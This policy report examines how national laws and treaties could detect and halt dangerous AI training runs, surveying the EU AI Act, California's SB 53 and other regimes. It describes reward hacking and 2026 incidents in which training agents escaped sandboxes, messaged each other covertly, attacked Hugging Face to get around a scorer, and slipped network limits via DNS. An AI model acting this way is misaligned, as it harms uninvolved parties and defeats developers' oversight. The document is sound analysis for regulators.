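# Enforcing national laws and treaties against dangerous AI training runs

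## What makes a training run dangerous, and what would it take to enforce a rule against it?

A training run is a continuous computation that changes an AI model's parameters using data or feedback. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carry out the largest runs, in data centres full of specialised chips. Some researchers, governments and staff at these companies fear that a large run could produce a system its makers cannot control, and that they could lose control of it before releasing it, or perhaps even before training ends. Proposals to prevent this range from national licensing laws to a treaty banning runs above a certain size. All of them require someone who can detect a forbidden run and stop it, and how hard that is depends a good deal on what happens during a run.

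### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with fixed rules of arithmetic that turn an input (usually text) into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The parameters start out random. In the first large training run, called pretraining, the developer feeds in text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. Software compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which takes a fair amount of factual knowledge and some ability to program and reason.

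Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the computers perform roughly two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies the rule to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and gets about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

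Lawmakers can use figures like this to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on the model's provider. Some researchers prefer 10^26. Osogami reports the criticism that both numbers are arbitrary, but concedes that nobody yet has a better measure for existential risks than training computation.

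Post-training is everything the developer does to the parameters after that first run. It usually begins with worked examples of good answers. Most of the reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. In RL, the model attempts tasks, the developer's software scores the attempts, and the parameters change to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The loop runs as follows. The developer starts many copies of the current model and gives each one a task, some tools (a command line, say, or a browser) and a sandbox, which is a computing environment cut off from everything else. A model that works through a task in this way, choosing one action after another, is an agent. Each copy carries on until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget, and the record of that one attempt is a rollout. A program then scores the result: the code passes its tests or fails them, the answer matches the key or doesn't.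 Finally comes the update. In the simplest version each rollout $\tau$ pushes the parameters $\theta$ by an amount

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

where $R$ is the rollout's score, $\bar{R}$ is the average score of all attempts at the same task, and the last factor is the change of parameters that would make this rollout more probable. Rollouts that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The changed model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

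That formula includes only the rollout and its score. It doesn't account for whether the developer would have approved of how the agent got the score, unless the scoring program checks for that. Suppose eight copies attempt a task that, by mistake, has no legitimate solution. Seven work honestly and score 0, while one finds the answer key and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating rollout gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125, which means the update can reinforce only cheating on such a task.

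This happens in practice, and engineers call it reward hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI described two cases from its own training runs in a technical report on a break-in at another company. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could query but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and collected the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site. The site's interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time there. In both cases, the update then made such conduct more likely. OpenAI later searched the models' written reasoning and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent during one run. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that at the scale of its runs it is difficult to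 make sure every task can be solved in the intended way.

### The case for not building some agents at all

Reward hacking of this kind is mostly a nuisance as long as the agent is weak. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider stronger agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They focus on long-term planning agents, which can plan over long periods and, in the worrying case, do so far better than people. If training has made such an agent pursue reward, it has a reason to protect that reward from interference. The people most likely to interfere are those who can correct it or switch it off, so deceiving them or taking control away from them would help it secure reward, whatever its original task was. They argue that this incentive arises for RL agents and for long-term planning agents more generally.

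The second half of the argument, which matters most for policy, is about testing. Ordinary safety regulation lets a company build a product, test it, and sell it if it passes. Testing a sufficiently capable planner reveals little, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent might let it do real damage. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). They would also strictly control the resources needed to build one. Because nobody can safely measure the dangerous capability directly, they would count a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it *might* have the capability. They don't say how much is enough, and Osogami points out that training computation is the only specific criterion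 they offer.

A sceptic can answer that nobody trains the agent this argument describes. Companies start from a model of human text and add RL on tasks that end after hours or days, rather than training a machine to maximise reward over years. Engineers also find and fix faults. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. In one of its tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut a model's propensity to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past misbehaviour with new monitoring, the monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

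This seems about right for many faults in current models, but it is less reassuring about more capable ones. OpenAI's statement about patches covers only faults that have been observed, and the company found the upward trend in cheating by looking back through old rollouts after something had gone badly wrong. It could find the trend because the models openly described what they were doing in the reasoning text they produce while working. Models may not always do this. Fortune (2026) notes research, some of it from Anthropic, in which this text did not always reflect a model's actual motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions there. Cohen and colleagues make a conditional claim about agents that can recognize a test, so success in correcting agents that can't or don't is only weak evidence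 against it.

A separate disagreement is over what a rule should limit. Osogami accepts the danger but thinks training computation is the wrong trigger, because much of an agent's skill at reasoning comes from computation it uses later, while working on a task. He would instead limit how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own. Such a rule would restrict how people use a model but still let them train it, so it wouldn't help if the danger arises during training.

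### What has already happened before release

An agent trained with RL needs tools and something to use them on, so for weeks or months before release the developer runs large numbers of copies that act on real computers. These copies often run without the safeguards that protect customers, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own research systems. The hundredfold improvement above applies only to the finished product. A rule that takes effect when a company offers a model to the public doesn't cover this period, and it never covers a model that the company intends to keep for itself.

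In July 2026 a model of that kind took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The internal model did most of the damage. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible.

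OpenAI traces the incident back to 8 May, when an agent in training was given a task that depended on files it could not reach. Looking for a way out, the agent attacked an internal software store, one of the few systems it could reach. Within days other agents were leaving notes for each other in the store, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. OpenAI says its training rewarded this kind of improvised communication in rare cases, and that this probably made the later behaviour more likely. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it out of service. OpenAI repaired it, closed the security holes it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

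The agents were communicating again on 8 July. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, and more than 70,000 messages and files from them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. These agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories.

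OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success, but they assumed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any code obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company to get around a check that OpenAI had never built. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

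OpenAI noticed on 19 July, when a different burst of activity on its own systems set off an alert. By then Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, and OpenAI, as a worried customer, had asked it whether any OpenAI data had leaked. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

The July agents were being tested, but the incident of 20 September happened during training, specifically RL training according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested the limits of its network and found that the service that looks up internet addresses could still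 reach the outside world. It used that route to send a trial question to a public chatbot, and when that worked, it sent 18 more.

This did very little harm, but it may be the more instructive case for a regulator because OpenAI had spent August preparing for something like it. Fortune reported that under the new procedure, monitoring software would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting trouble, and staff would pause the run at once if they could not rule out real trouble within another 30 minutes. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the alert came about 15 minutes after the agent got out and that a person was looking at it three minutes later. But the run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged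 the alert. OpenAI then searched its records and found that other agents had got out by the same route. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these escapes.

Engineers cannot always train such faults away by penalising them. OpenAI says that the reward signal in this run "already correctly penalised this behaviour", yet the agent still did it. A penalty makes behaviour rarer, but rare behaviour still turns up when a run produces enormous numbers of rollouts.

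Some of this evidence bears indirectly on extinction. In one step of Cohen and colleagues' argument, an agent with a dull task gets around human controls because they are in its way. That step used to sound the most like science fiction, but it has now happened, and the damage reached a company that had no part in the experiment. The rest of the argument requires an agent that can keep control against determined opposition and has a reason to, and neither incident shows one. Where METR's investigators found agents reasoning about doctoring their transcripts, the agents always meant to fool the automated scorer, never a human reader. OpenAI's terms for the investigation also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the two things it would help most to know here. The investigators could not query the main model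 either. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the affair a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is a judgement about future models, and reasonable people who have read the same transcripts could put the odds very differently. A government doesn't need to settle those odds before asking whether it could stop a run it had forbidden.

### Five links

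For a rule against a training run to be enforceable, five things have to hold.

- The rule has to cover the dangerous act itself, at the time it takes place (coverage).
- Somebody with the power to respond has to find out about a violation (detection).
- They have to be able to show who is responsible (attribution).
- They have to be able to halt the run before the harm is done or beyond reversing (timely stopping).
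- Breaking the rule has to cost the violator more than it gains (deterrence).

The 2026 incidents strained most of these, even though conditions were easy, with one company dealing with runs on its own premises and having no wish to hide them from itself. Any rule tied to release would have failed to cover the July incident. Detection took 11 days from the agents' first access to the internet that month. Mediafax reports that in another case an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. Outsiders may do even worse. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed a further incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it.

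The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The attribution came from OpenAI, which investigated and told Hugging Face what it found. A company or state that has deliberately broken a ban cannot be counted on to do the same.

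Enforcement fails if any one of these steps fails, however well the others work. Inspectors who can see every data centre in a country can't stop a run that no law forbids. A perfect ban with perfect detection also fails if the order to stop arrives after the model has copied itself elsewhere, or after the company has what it wanted. Even if coverage, detection, attribution and stopping each work four times out of five, independently of one another, all four work together only about 41 per cent of the time.

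Enforcement needs deterrence because no authority will be able to stop every forbidden run. Even if an authority stops 95 per cent of them, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is about 64 per cent, so it matters a great deal that few people try. Whether they try depends on the other links. Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion from a run and has a one in five chance of being caught and identified. The penalty then has to exceed $50 billion to make the run a bad bet, and that assumes the developer shares the authorities' view of the danger or at least fears the fine. A developer who sincerely believes the run is safe will consider only the fine. If the developer expects the finished model to put them beyond anyone's reach, even the fine won't deter them, and the authorities can only rely on stopping the run in time.

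## Which national laws reach a model while it is still being trained?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission before it starts a large training run. The closest are the EU's AI Act and a California statute called SB 53. Both create duties that begin before or during training and that the company must carry out itself. Neither gives any official an express power to stop a run. It is unclear whether the European duties apply to a model that its developer is only testing or never means to sell. That question was hypothetical until the Hugging Face break-in, which involved such a model.

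### What the AI Act requires during training

The EU's AI Act is a product-safety law. Its rules for general-purpose models bind companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market, which means first making it available there in the course of business. The EU kept this condition when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

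The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means a danger specific to the most capable models and large enough to matter across the Union. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company can contest this classification but has to prove that its model is an exception, and that its duties continue in the meantime. The company can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards those as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it is currently reviewing the threshold.

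The Commission generally expects companies to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. RL rollouts probably count too, since the developer generates them to train on them, so a long RL phase should raise the total even when most attempts fail. The Commission excludes tests that only measure the model, experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of separate models that score the attempts. It also excludes the training of the "parent" in distillation, where a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one. A company could therefore train a very large parent, keep it in-house, and sell a small model whose official total includes none of the parent's own training.

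Frontier companies reach these thresholds quickly. To estimate a run's size from its hardware, the Commission offers the formula

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the running time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of each chip, and $U$ the fraction of that speed the company achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them get to 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, and to California's threshold of 10^26 in about 29.

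The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Companies budget their computation in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before pretraining starts and to base the notice on that estimate. If the two weeks started only when the model met the threshold, the notice could arrive well after a short run had ended. The notice states the expected FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the company estimated it. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts training.

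Article 55 sets the more demanding duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its text. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development as well as from its sale or use. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the machines that hold it. The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pretraining run and to include RL and anything else the same developer later does to the model. The developer must assess risk throughout the life cycle, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions.

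Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a company breaks the law if it starts a large reinforcement learning run on a model meant for sale and hasn't considered whether the run itself is dangerous. But Article 55 only requires the company to assess and mitigate the risks, and it sets no level of risk at which training must stop.

A company that further trains somebody else's model faces looser rules. The Commission treats it as responsible for a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could add nearly 10^25 FLOP of RL without reaching that threshold. That is almost enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk if the company had spent it on a model of its own. The one-third figure is only a guide. The Commission says that few modifications reach it today, and that it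 chose the figure with future practice in mind.

### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand information. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It can then bring in independent experts and require access to the model, including source code. Before asking for access, it may question the company about internal testing and safeguards, so the Act anticipates that officials may look into what happens before release.

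The power that matters most for a dangerous run is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level
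- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate risk. To change how a company handles that risk during training, the Commission would therefore have to use the second item, which requires it to complete an evaluation first.

The Commission might then be able to ask for a pause, since Article 93 doesn't define mitigation measures and stopping a run is an obvious way to mitigate its risk. But the only drastic measures the article names concern sale, which suggests that its drafters had a finished product in mind. A company that wanted to continue training would therefore have a respectable argument in court.

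A negotiated pause seems more likely. Under the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. This could work well with a developer that is worried about its own model, but consulting a board, obtaining access and completing an evaluation would take far longer than the few hours OpenAI's staff needed to stop the September run.

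### The argument over escapes during testing

All of these powers depend on the Act applying. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins at other organisations, and that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

The plainest wording of the EU AI Act supports the lawyers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market. Recital 25, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, repeats the exclusion for product-oriented work (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The duties in Article 55 apply only to a "provider", meaning a company that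 develops a model and places it on the market. If OpenAI never places its internal research model on the market, there is arguably no provider and no general-purpose model for those duties to cover.

The Commission can reply that parts of the Act make little sense if none of its obligations apply before a model is sold. A company may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, so the Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify when they are *developing* a model with systemic risk. Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from development. The guidelines require companies to report self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters to an outside system, as a serious incident, and this is at least as dangerous before release as after.

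These positions can be reconciled, at least for a model headed for the European market. On one possible reading, Article 2(8) protects the activity of testing, but a company that goes on to sell the model must answer for how it handled risk throughout development. The Commission could then examine an escape afterwards and penalise a poor risk assessment, but it would have a weak basis for intervening during the tests. The guidelines support this reading. Under them, companies still training a model are expected to give notice if they are doing so "with a view to placing the model on the market", which does not cover a company that intends to keep its model for itself.

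A developer's internal use of a model can also bring it under the Act. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. So if a research model writes much of the code behind a chatbot sold in Europe, its developer may already have placed it on the market without releasing it to anyone. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues more broadly that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU, such as the company's own staff there, use the output of a system running abroad. Article 2(8) exempts testing only until a developer places a system on the market *or puts it into service*, and Apollo takes the second phrase to include a company's own use.

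Even this reading may not cover the Hugging Face case, because the agents were being tested, and testing before any internal deployment is arguably outside the Act on Apollo's interpretation too. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same research model was already doing useful work elsewhere in the company. Another obstacle is that the Act defines putting into service as supply for use *in the Union*, while OpenAI does most of its research in San Francisco. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, though a lab whose research feeds into its next product would struggle to meet the "solely" condition.

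Article 2(8) doesn't protect "testing in real world conditions", but that doesn't bring an agent on another company's servers under the Act. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agent's activity as a trial.

On balance, the Commission has a fair case about any model OpenAI sells in the Union, which may include GPT-5.6 Sol, and a much weaker one about the internal research model. The guidelines are not binding, by their own terms, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a company has the strongest legal protection for the models it keeps furthest from the public, though someone who fears a dangerous training run would probably want those models to be the least protected.

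### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, avoids most of this argument because it applies from the start of training. The enacted text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a frontier model, which is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total expressly includes RL and other later changes, so a company that pretrains with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of RL exceeds the threshold. Computation the company intends to use also counts, so its duties can begin before it reaches the threshold.

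The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write and publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it measures dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must then comply with its framework, so it breaks the law if it has committed to pause training at some level of capability and carries on. But the statute lists only the topics a framework must cover and lets the company decide what to say about them, so California can't add a commitment to pause if the company leaves it out.

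Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It's unclear whether this covers training. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the summaries only have to cover internal *use*, which the statute doesn't define. A cautious company would report on agents that act on real computers during RL, but a company could also call that development and not report it.

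Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. Release here means making the model available to third parties other than those mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. The state doesn't have to approve the report.

The part of SB 53 that people expected to apply in July 2026 is the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. The four statutory definitions show why:

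- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, *and* death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents' conduct matches part of this definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the risk has to be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Four downloaded code repositories are a long way from that.
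- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. There was plainly some loss of control, but again no injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last definition requires no injury and is the closest fit, and California would have had to use it to claim the case. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not deception of the developer. But it is debatable whether planning to fool an automated scorer amounts to deceiving OpenAI, and whether the episode demonstrated a *materially* increased risk of catastrophe.

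Despite what headlines suggested, SB 53 does cover models that a company hasn't released, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The break-in falls outside the law mostly because the law requires serious harm. The legislature chose this requirement deliberately. A California State Assembly committee analysis records amendments that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The motive was reasonable, since reports of trivial faults can overwhelm agencies. But when a danger may leave no time to react once it appears, near misses are most of the evidence a government can hope to get beforehand.

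OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to apply the law to frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to keep models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

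This definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the September escape, because no third party's secrets were at stake. It also does not clearly cover a model that copies its own parameters to a rented server, because the confidential information would belong to the developer. That might be the most alarming incident of all. The proposed cybersecurity requirements might make such an escape less likely, but a duty to prevent escapes is different from a duty to report them to the government, and in July the state imposed neither.

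An earlier Californian bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went considerably further. Before starting to train a very large model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down fully. The shutdown requirement also covered training itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have gone with the original. The bill would have ensured that developers had a working off switch, which is what failed in September 2026, but it would not have set rules for when to use it.

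SB 53 gives no one that kind of power either. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. Violations carry civil penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and government checks their claims, as a way to produce evidence for later laws. California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, according to the report. Its account of SB 53's purpose sounds right, but the law depends almost entirely on the company to stop a run.

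### Other states and the federal government

Ziosi says New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definitions as SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The version that the legislature first passed would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Even the original version would have done little about the training run itself, because it regulated deployment. Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same limitation to the extent that it follows California's approach.

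Two other Californian bills address who should check companies' claims, though neither would have let an auditor halt a training run. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Outside auditors with access to a company's training records could help the state considerably in detecting dangerous runs, because it now learns of dangers mainly from the company itself and from employees whom SB 53 protects when they report them.

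The United States has no binding federal rule on frontier training. It had a partial one until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, which would be a large exception if the government ever sponsored its own training run.

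Members of Congress have proposed further measures, but Congress has enacted none of them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 under which an independent body would license the developers of powerful models. The licence could cover training directly if Congress wrote it that way. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would forbid a company to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The prohibition applies to deployment, but taking part in the programme could let officials examine a model earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would limit the size of future runs but not restrict what companies train in the data centres they already have.

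The federal government instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

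The accord might still have some effect. A board committee can stop its own company's run immediately, which no government can lawfully do at present, and an external auditor may see things that a regulator doesn't. But the committee answers to a board that also wants the product, and companies that haven't signed have made no commitment. The signatories have mostly made similar commitments before, so the accord is better evidence of what the administration is prepared to ask for than of what will happen inside a data centre.

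### China and the United Kingdom

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the country's main rules on generative AI in 2023 with six other government bodies. A company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials who inspect a provider can require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how its algorithms work. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, they can order it to suspend its service.

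Those requirements cover more of the training process than anything in SB 53, but they apply no earlier than Europe's do. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab that trained a dangerous model and never released it would have no obligations under them.

China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review, issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies, apply to research itself. Institutions that do ethically sensitive work in AI must set up an ethics committee and get its approval before a project begins. Certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, also need a second review by outside experts. The committee can suspend or end a project it has approved. However, the committee belongs to the institution whose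 work it reviews, and it is uncertain whether a company would classify a reinforcement learning run on a general-purpose model as a project that needs review.

Enforcement in China is uneven. The Cyberspace Administration often works through campaigns, such as one it opened in April 2025 against misuse of AI, and usually targets unregistered services, missing labels and forbidden content. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have halted a frontier training run, but that may be weak evidence of what the authorities could do. Chinese officials can summon a company's executives and expect compliance without citing a specific power, so if the leadership came to fear a particular run, the exemption for research would probably not protect it. A rival government would find it hard to rely on China to intervene this way, because it can't tell from the published rules when officials would order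 a halt or whether they had done so.

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier training, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

| Law | Trigger | Duty during training | Power to halt a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate risk from the start of pretraining, though Article 2(8) may exclude testing before sale | None express; the Commission might request a pause as a mitigation measure after an evaluation |
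| California SB 53 | Starting to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, RL included; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risk from internal use; report critical incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework inspired by SB 53 | Disclosure on the Californian model | None in that model |
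| White House Accord | Signature by one of six companies | Voluntary internal controls, external auditor and board committee | Only the company's own |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None for a lab that offers no public service | Officials can suspend the service |
| China's 2023 ethics-review measures | Ethically sensitive research, including some AI projects | Committee approval before the project and review during it | The institution's own committee can suspend or end the project |
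| United Kingdom | No statute | None; testing by agreement | None |

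## What has happened when authorities used these laws?

By the end of November 2026, no authority in Europe or the United States was publicly known to have fined a frontier developer over how it trained or tested a model, or to have ordered one to stop. The European Commission had sent companies several rounds of questions. California had sued OpenAI, but under unfair business practice and public nuisance laws that are decades older than SB 53.

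It was early to expect much more, since the Commission had held its powers for less than four months and SB 53 had been in force for less than a year. But the record already gives some idea of how officials learn of an incident and how long they take to act.

### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within four weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, but both dates could be right if the Office sent the requests in batches.

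One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, and dealt largely with copyright. The other set dealt with safety, covering security, evaluation by outside experts, and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Some of these questions touch on training, but the one about monitoring concerns finished products.

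The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, the Act lets a company ignore a simple request about certain AI systems and penalises only a false or misleading answer, but for general-purpose models, ignoring a request can also bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

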